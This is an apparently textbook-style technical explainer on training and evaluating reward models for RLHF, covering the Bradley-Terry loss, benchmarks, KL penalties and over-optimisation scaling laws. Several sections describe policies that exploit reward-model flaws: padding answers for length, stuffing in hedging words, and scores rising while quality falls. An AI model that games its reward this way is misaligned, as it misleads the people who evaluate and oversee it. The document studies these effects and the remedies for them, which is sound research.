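Disagreement among raters limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If every pair were equally hard and raters chose independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that each rater picks the more popular response about 84% of the time. A model that always predicted the more popular response would then match only about 84% of individual labels. With 63% agreement, the limit would be about 75%.

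Developers can raise agreement between raters by discarding difficult cases. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three were still far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, and 7,118 pairs remained. This gives a cleaner training signal, but the reward model never learns from responses that half the raters love and half dislike.

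### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which also suits the ranking of sports teams. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

An item with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can more easily produce a score that may be any real number, so we write $s_i=e^{r_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

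$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is the log-odds of the choice.

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and maximising that sum is the same as minimising the average of

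$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset. Here $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the reward model scores one letter of condolence 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first letter with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the rater chooses the first letter and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the rater chooses the second.

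| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher score | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When a rater agrees with the model, the gradient pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other choice. When a rater disagrees, the gradient pushes them together with a force of 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters choose the first letter, the pushes balance and the difference stays at 1. If 84 choose it, the difference settles at about 1.7. If all 100 do, the difference keeps growing until training ends or further growth would make the predictions for other pairs worse.

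### Scores without a zero

Adding 5 to both letters' scores changes neither their difference nor the loss, so the data can't determine the zero point. Since raters compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant could differ for every prompt, and a letter that scores 2 may be worse, relative to what was possible for its prompt, than a poem that scores −4.

An answer checker gives +1 only when the answer matches the reference, but a preference reward model could give +1 to the best response in a group or to the worst. The final reward model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on one set of test responses. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that responses written by their raters averaged zero, but this sets only the average over all prompts.

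The size of the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference. A gap of 1 always means a 73% predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, so doubling every score would change the predictions and usually make the loss worse.

A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which gives very little information about its score. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 models each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, plenty to estimate one score per model. A reward model works despite the sparse data because it predicts scores from the text, so what it learns from one response can help it score another. Sun and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how smoothly the true reward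 varies, the estimated differences in reward between responses approach the true ones as the data grows.

### The network that produces the score

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The replacement turns it into a single number:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}+b$$

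Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ is the language model's state at the response's last token, a long list of numbers that represents the text, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned. A language model reads from left to right, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole response. The constant $b$ cancels from every comparison, which again shows that the zero point is arbitrary. *CRISP* (2026) uses this design for reward models that judge cultural propriety. It initialises $\mathbf{w}$ randomly and trains all the parameters of the underlying language model too.

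A reward model that starts from a language model already has a knowledge of language that it could not learn from a few thousand comparisons. It can also be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model of the larger size was sometimes unstable.

Developers commonly train for only one epoch, or one pass through the data, because a large network can quickly memorise which response won each comparison. But *CRISP* used two epochs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list their best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, and eight of these models had trained for two epochs.

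### Rankings, margins and ratings

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same text eight times. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same update and averaging their losses:

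$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

where $K$ is the number of responses and the sum covers every pair in the ranking. The network then needs to process each response only once, and a prompt with nine responses no longer counts six times as much as one with four.

Another option is to model the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best of all nine responses, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to $e^{r}$. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert notes that the early open model Starling used this kind of loss.

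The basic loss ignores how strongly a rater preferred the chosen response. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 added a margin $m$ that was larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m)$$

With a margin of 1, the pair of letters scored 1.2 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, and the scores must differ by 2 to bring the loss back to 0.31. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought little benefit at larger scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiply the whole loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. This works like showing the model the strongest preferences three times, without requiring any particular difference in scores.

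Regression trains the reward model to predict the rating a person gave a single response, without using comparisons. The loss is the squared error. In HelpSteer2, 0 means "not helpful" and 4 means "perfectly helpful", so the scores have a fixed zero and developers can use them to set a minimum standard.

Earlier evidence on whether ratings or preferences train better reward models was hard to interpret because the datasets differed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so they could train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each. The table shows accuracy on the first version of RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response.

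| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression and the best Bradley-Terry model differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to matter on a test of this size. The choice between ratings and comparisons therefore seems less important than using the strength of the preference well. Combining ratings and comparisons helped a little, presumably because each contains information the other lacks. Extending the second stage's parameter changes by about 50% raised the score to 94.1.

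### One scale for all raters

Under the Bradley-Terry model, every response to a prompt has one true score, and raters disagree only because their judgements are noisy. Wang, He and colleagues tested this assumption on datasets in which several people judged the same responses. In MultiPref, raters preferred opposite responses in 45.6% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness marks differed by at least 2 points out of 4 for 43.5% of responses, and 24.3% got both high and low marks.

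Noise alone could produce some of this disagreement, especially when two responses are about equally good. But the amount of disagreement depends heavily on what raters are asked to judge. Raters in MultiPref agreed completely on harmlessness for 87.1% of pairs. Frequent clusters of high and low marks also suggest that people want different things, such as a brief letter or a long one.

A single score can't represent such a split. Suppose 60% of people prefer the brief letter by 0.1 on some scale of benefit, and 40% prefer the long one by 1. The long letter is better by 0.34 on average. But 60% of the labels favour the brief letter, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher. Wang, He and colleagues cite a proof that, when raters differ in ways the model has no information about, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by a Borda count. Here, that means ranking them by how often people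 would prefer them to the alternatives, regardless of how much anyone gains.

Wang, He and colleagues instead train a model to produce a range of possible scores for each response. For helpfulness, its scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses on which raters roughly agreed and 63.2% of those that received both high and low marks. The model can therefore predict some disagreement from the text, but it also often predicts disagreement where raters roughly agreed. Reinforcement learning still requires a single score, and their training run used the average.

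Knowing what people like in general is not enough to serve one person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests models on individual users' preferences. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas.

### Consistent preferences and logistic noise

A ranking based on a single score per letter can't be circular. If letter A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The model also predicts how often raters will prefer A to C. If they prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

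A group of raters can break this rule even if every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks the letters A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit gives all three letters the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, although every pair has a two-to-one majority.

In his lecture, Lambert adds that one person's preferences can be inconsistent when the choice is complex, and change over time and with how a question is framed. It is unclear how often circular preferences occur in real preference data, so it is hard to say how much damage they do.

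The assumption of logistic noise determines the exact curve that links score differences to choices, and another curve would give different scores for the same data. Sun and colleagues argue that the choice of curve matters little, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. As a simpler alternative, they propose labeling every chosen response 1 and every rejected one 0, training an ordinary classifier on individual responses, and using its log-odds as the score.

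Researchers compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better with noisier labels. The raters were simulated using other reward models, and their errors followed a logistic curve, so the experiments can't show how well either method works with other kinds of errors.

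Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences between reward scores as well as their order. These differences affect both the policy-gradient update and the optimal policy under a KL penalty, whereas picking the best of 500 responses depends only on which score is highest.

Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which would put all prompts on a common scale. This improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. However, the raters were simulated, and real people might find it much harder to say whether a letter of condolence is better than an explanation of photosynthesis.

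### How accurate reward models are

The reward model that scored 94.1 on the first RewardBench scores 76.7 on its successor, RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues made the new test harder by using four responses for each prompt, normally with only one correct, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in other tests.

The top score in their comparison was 84.1, by the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B:

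| Part of the test | What the reward model has to recognise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | an answer that stays on topic | 98.4 |
| Safety | when to refuse and when to comply | 96.7 |
| Factuality | an answer without false statements | 84.6 |
| Ties | several equally good answers | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | an answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |

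The weakest result is on rules that a short program could check perfectly. The part on ties uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training might teach a policy to always give the same right answer, such as "green".

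In a later comparison, *Skill-RM* (2026) still lists 84.1 as the best score for a model that produces a single number. Its own system, a language model that follows an evaluation procedure, scores 85.0. Much of the progress since the first RewardBench seems to come from data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, including 26 million that people and language models curated together. On average, its 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

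RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can recognise objectively better answers, which is a different task from predicting what people prefer. Wang, He and colleagues report that another model in the Skywork series, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 70.6% on a test of human preferences between two responses. That is close to the rate at which raters agree with one another.

A reward model with a high benchmark score doesn't always produce a good policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. But when they trained policies with PPO, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped, particularly when they came from a different starting model than the policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had already found in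 *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. Developers should therefore test a reward model in the actual training setup before relying on it.

### Correctness classifiers

The correctness classifiers of Cobbe and colleagues and of Lightman and colleagues look much like preference reward models, but they learn from right/wrong labels instead of comparisons. Let the label $c$ be 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Lambert explains, the network makes a prediction at every token of the solution, and the loss is the average cross-entropy over its $T$ tokens:

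$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c\log p_t+(1-c)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the classifier's predicted probability, after reading the first $t$ tokens, that the solution will end with the right answer. If $p_t$ is 0.6, the loss at that token is 0.51 when the final answer is right and 0.92 when it is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues also kept training the model to predict the next token, while Lightman and colleagues did not.

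Every token gets the same label, so wrong steps are labelled correct if the final answer is right. The predictions can still be informative. Early in a solution, the best prediction is the share of similar beginnings that lead to a right answer. The prediction should fall after a step that usually leads to failure, even though nobody labelled that step individually.

The classifier outputs the probability that a solution is correct, so a score means the same thing on every problem. Among solutions like those in the training data, nine out of ten that score 0.9 should be correct. The scores can also show that all eight attempts at a problem are probably wrong, which a preference reward model's scores can't.

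### A Bradley-Terry model trained on right and wrong answers

Developers sometimes use correctness labels to build preference pairs. They take a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, mark the right one as "chosen", and train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert writes that this practice caused much of the confusion over the term "outcome reward model". He classes the resulting model as a Bradley-Terry model because it is trained with that loss and gives one score for the whole response.

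The scores of this hybrid are closely related to a classifier's. Suppose two solutions have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being right, independently of each other. If exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the first are

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}=\exp\left(\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the log-odds of being right as the scores. The hybrid therefore learns the same scores as a classifier would, except for an unknown constant for each problem. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a score difference of 2.2, and so do 0.5 and 0.1. The hybrid's scores can be used to rank solutions to the same problem by how likely they are to be right, but not to distinguish a problem that the policy almost always solves from one on which it usually fails.

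The hybrid also learns nothing from problems whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, since these provide no pair of a right and a wrong solution. The classifier can use all of those solutions. The hybrid is enough for choosing the best of several attempts at one problem, but a developer who wants to know whether the chosen attempt is good enough to use needs the classifier's probability.

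## What happens when a model is trained against a preference score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that raters preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained against a preference reward model, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated examples that people had written. Because the policy learns whatever raises the score, it can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and the raters' biases.

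### From score to update

Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, and some reward models spread their scores much more widely than others. Developers therefore often standardise the scores before training:

$$r'=\frac{r-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes versions of PPO that estimate the score's mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ from the initial policy's responses, then keep both fixed. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code for RLHF standardises the score of each new response. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) standardises the advantages. Some developers also clip extreme scores to a set limit. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends a loose limit and reports that training followed much the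 same course with and without rescaling.

The KL penalty then lowers the reward for responses that the policy is much more likely to write than the reference model is. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose two letters of condolence score 2.0 and 1.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy is about 163,000 times as likely as the reference model to write the first letter, perhaps because the letter is full of phrases that the reward model overrates, but only 20 times as likely to write the second. The penalties are about 1.2 and 0.3, so the first letter's reward falls to 0.8 and the second's to 1.1.

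| | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 12 | 3 |
| KL cost | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Advantage, with the mean subtracted | −0.15 | +0.15 |

Without the penalty, the advantages would be +0.3 and −0.3. The penalty reverses their order, so the update makes the lower-scoring letter more likely. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a score gap of 0.6 should shift the odds between the letters by a factor of $\exp(0.6/0.1)$, or about 400. The policy has already shifted them by $\exp(12-3)$, or about 8,100, so the update moves them part of the way back.

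Any $\beta$ above 0.067 reverses the order in this example. If developers first divided the scores by a $\sigma_0$ of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.022, because only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters.

PPO usually subtracts the penalty at each token and adds the score at the last token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an option to divide the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation without shifting their mean. Shifting the mean would add the same amount to every token's reward, so the total would depend on length. If the shift added 0.01 per token, a 300-token letter would gain 1.5 more than a 150-token letter.

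GRPO puts an estimate of the KL divergence in the loss instead of the reward, which changes the training signal. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares the two placements for two common estimates. The first is the log-ratio in the table above. The second, which GRPO uses, is $\rho-1-\log\rho$, where $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for one token. It is never negative and varies less between samples than the log-ratio.

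| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | correct gradient, stable training | gradient averages zero, unstable training |
| $\rho-1-\log\rho$ | biased gradient, training collapsed | biased gradient, stable training |

Putting the log-ratio in the loss has no average effect on the update, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias it, so the term only adds noise. GRPO's version does pull the policy toward the reference model, but its gradient weights each token by the reference model's probability instead of the policy's. This amounts to penalising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so the formula for the optimal policy doesn't quite apply. The correct version also produced the best models in Shah and colleagues' experiments, which used mathematics problems with checked answers rather than preference scores.

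InstructGPT's objective has one more term, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because training on the score alone had lowered performance on public language benchmarks.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Measuring this directly would require people to judge responses at many points in many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy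 against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

They measured distance from the initial policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gold score's gain over the initial policy followed these curves, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

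The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=\exp(a/b-1)$. At $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, the gold score is back where it started. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, chosen here only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

Noise explains part of the gap between the learned score and the gold score. If the learned score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting responses with high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. When noise and quality have equal variance, a 2-point rise in the score brings an average rise of only 1 point in quality. But such noise can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the patterns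 it learned no longer hold.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the example, stopping at a divergence of 7.4 gives a gain of 1.36, compared with 0.98 at a divergence of 25. The learned score keeps rising past the peak, so developers need another measure, such as human judgements of a sample of responses, to find the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

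Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on them. If developers do this $k$ times at equal intervals, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the predicted gain becomes

$$R=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

At a divergence of 25, four rounds would raise the gain in the example from 0.98 to 4.44. This extrapolation is optimistic because it assumes that each round is as productive as the first and that the distances add together. Ouyang and colleagues collected some comparisons of responses from policies trained with PPO, but most of their data came from earlier models.

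### What later work adds to the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that the gain can be at most

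$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm appears because searching more responses has diminishing returns. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses. The other limit, $K$, applies because a policy that must stay close to the reference model can't strongly favour the best responses. $K$ should therefore grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If $p$ is close to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the KL divergence worth allowing but raises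 the bound on the gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, a line in $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and have not tested the rule on a policy in training or on human preferences.

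### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model that ranks responses accurately can still make training slow, because the policy gradient depends on the differences between scores. Suppose one reward model ranks four letters correctly and scores them 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03. Another scores the same letters 6, 8, 7 and 9, which puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order. With mean subtraction, the second model's advantages are up to 100 times larger, so training against it moves the policy much faster, and mostly in the right direction.

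Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise using the reward variance, which measures how much the score varies across the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

when other features of the training setup stay the same. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while a very inaccurate one is fast.

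To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with leave-one-out REINFORCE, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained several new reward models on different mixtures of comparisons and put all the scores on a common scale. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order.

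| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other models' responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the initial policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the initial policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the initial policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, learned rewards can lead to over-optimisation, where the true reward stops rising sooner and may fall.

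After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone had a slightly negative correlation, but only because the comparison included the artificially compressed reward. Variance isn't enough by itself either. Of four public reward models, the least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but this didn't lead to a higher true reward.

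The table also shows that training the reward model only on comparisons of the current policy's own responses raised its accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on other responses by 13 points. An even mixture of the two kinds of comparisons kept most of the gain on the policy's responses and most of the accuracy on others. Reward models that did well only on other models' responses tended to cause reward hacking.

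These results help explain why RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of best-of-16 selection much better than they predicted the results of PPO. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-$n$ sampling, but in reinforcement learning the spread of its scores also matters, and that spread depends on the policy. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, even though its division by the standard deviation stretches small differences and should therefore reduce the problem of low variance.

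### Turning scores into a few levels

Stretching small differences helps only if they reflect real differences in quality. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that many don't. They asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several right answers. One leading reward model, Skywork V1, gave these scores to seven of the answers:

| Answer | Won a title? | Score |
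|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

If a group contained only the answers Djokovic and Farah, training would reward one right answer and penalise the other. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. They measure it with specificity, the share of pairs of equally good responses that get nearly equal scores. They also measure discriminative ability, the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores clearly higher.

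A reward model can rank better responses above worse ones perfectly and still often give different scores to equally good responses. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, and the score adds uniform random variation of up to half a level in either direction. Better responses then always score higher, but 81% of equally good pairs differ by more than a tenth of a level, so ignoring differences smaller than that would leave most of these pairs with unequal scores. Rounding each score to the nearest level would remove these differences without losing any real ones.

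In practice, nobody knows where the levels are, so the method estimates them from the reward model's uncertainty. It scores each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time, and calculates how much the scores vary. It uses this variation to estimate the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a threshold $\Delta$. It then groups responses so that this probability is high for every pair in a group, and replaces each response's score with its group's rank.

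For Skywork V1, $\Delta$ is 10. If the repeated scores varied little, the method would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one group and the other four in a lower group. The three top answers would get equal rewards. But Cabal and Farah would get the same reward as the two wrong answers, so grouping can also erase real differences.

The next table gives the average of specificity and discriminative ability on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests ties.

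| Reward model | Original scores | Average of four noisy scores | Grouped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 63.3 | 80.6 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 64.2 | 70.7 |

GRM's specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, while its discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's own measure, which requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one, fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. The benefit depends heavily on how much one values treating equal answers equally.

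The middle column shows a low-compute form of ensemble. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models so that their mistakes might cancel out. This one didn't help, probably because all four scores came from the same network and shared its mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles did reduce over-optimisation, but one of these concludes that ensembles don't eliminate it.

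Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether grouping prevents a policy from exploiting a known bias. They trained reward models on comparisons in which 80% or 90% of the pairs favoured following the instructions and the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the pairs favoured hedging, a policy trained on the original scores filled its responses with these words and followed instructions less well. Grouping largely prevented this. Clipping extreme scores worked well when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging but very badly at 20%.

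The most practical test used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models and two strengths of KL penalty. Across three benchmarks, grouped scores did better than the original scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never significantly worse. The table shows accuracy on MATH, where the starting model scored 47.2.

| Reward model | Original, $\beta=0.01$ | Grouped, $\beta=0.01$ | Original, $\beta=0.05$ | Grouped, $\beta=0.05$ |
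|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Much of the benefit of grouping comes from limiting damage. With ArmoRM, training on either the original or the grouped scores left the model below its starting accuracy, but grouping prevented most of the loss. The claim that grouping never did significantly worse needs some care. One failed run with Skywork V2 lowered the average by 18 points, but with only three runs per setting, it also made the standard deviation so large that the drop didn't count as significant. With the original scores, the stronger KL penalty helped every reward model. Grouping slowed training by about 15%.

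Viswanathan and colleagues accept that a reward model's scores must vary for a policy to learn from them, but argue that this variance is useful when it separates good responses from bad ones. When equally good responses get different scores, the policy learns the reward model's quirks, some of which come from the raters.

### Longer answers

People often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, since it may contain more useful information. A reward model can learn this as a general preference for length, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Gao and colleagues mention that OpenAI had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

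One remedy is to subtract an estimate of the effect of length from the score. Suppose the letter that scored 2.0 has 300 words, the one that scored 1.4 has 150, and the reward model adds 0.5 per 100 words regardless of content. Without this bonus, the scores are 0.5 and 0.65, so the shorter letter scores higher. But the bonus is hard to estimate. If longer letters in the data were also kinder or more specific, a simple regression on length would count part of the effect of that quality as length bias, and training would favour letters that are too short.

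In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. These results come from training without a separate reward model, so correcting a reward model's score for length might work differently, though a policy that can no longer gain from length can still exploit other weaknesses in the score.

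Controlling for length is also important when testing the result. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* plots the rate at which judges prefer a model's summaries against the length of those summaries. Comparing models at similar lengths helps show whether training made the summaries better or only longer.

### Agreement with the user

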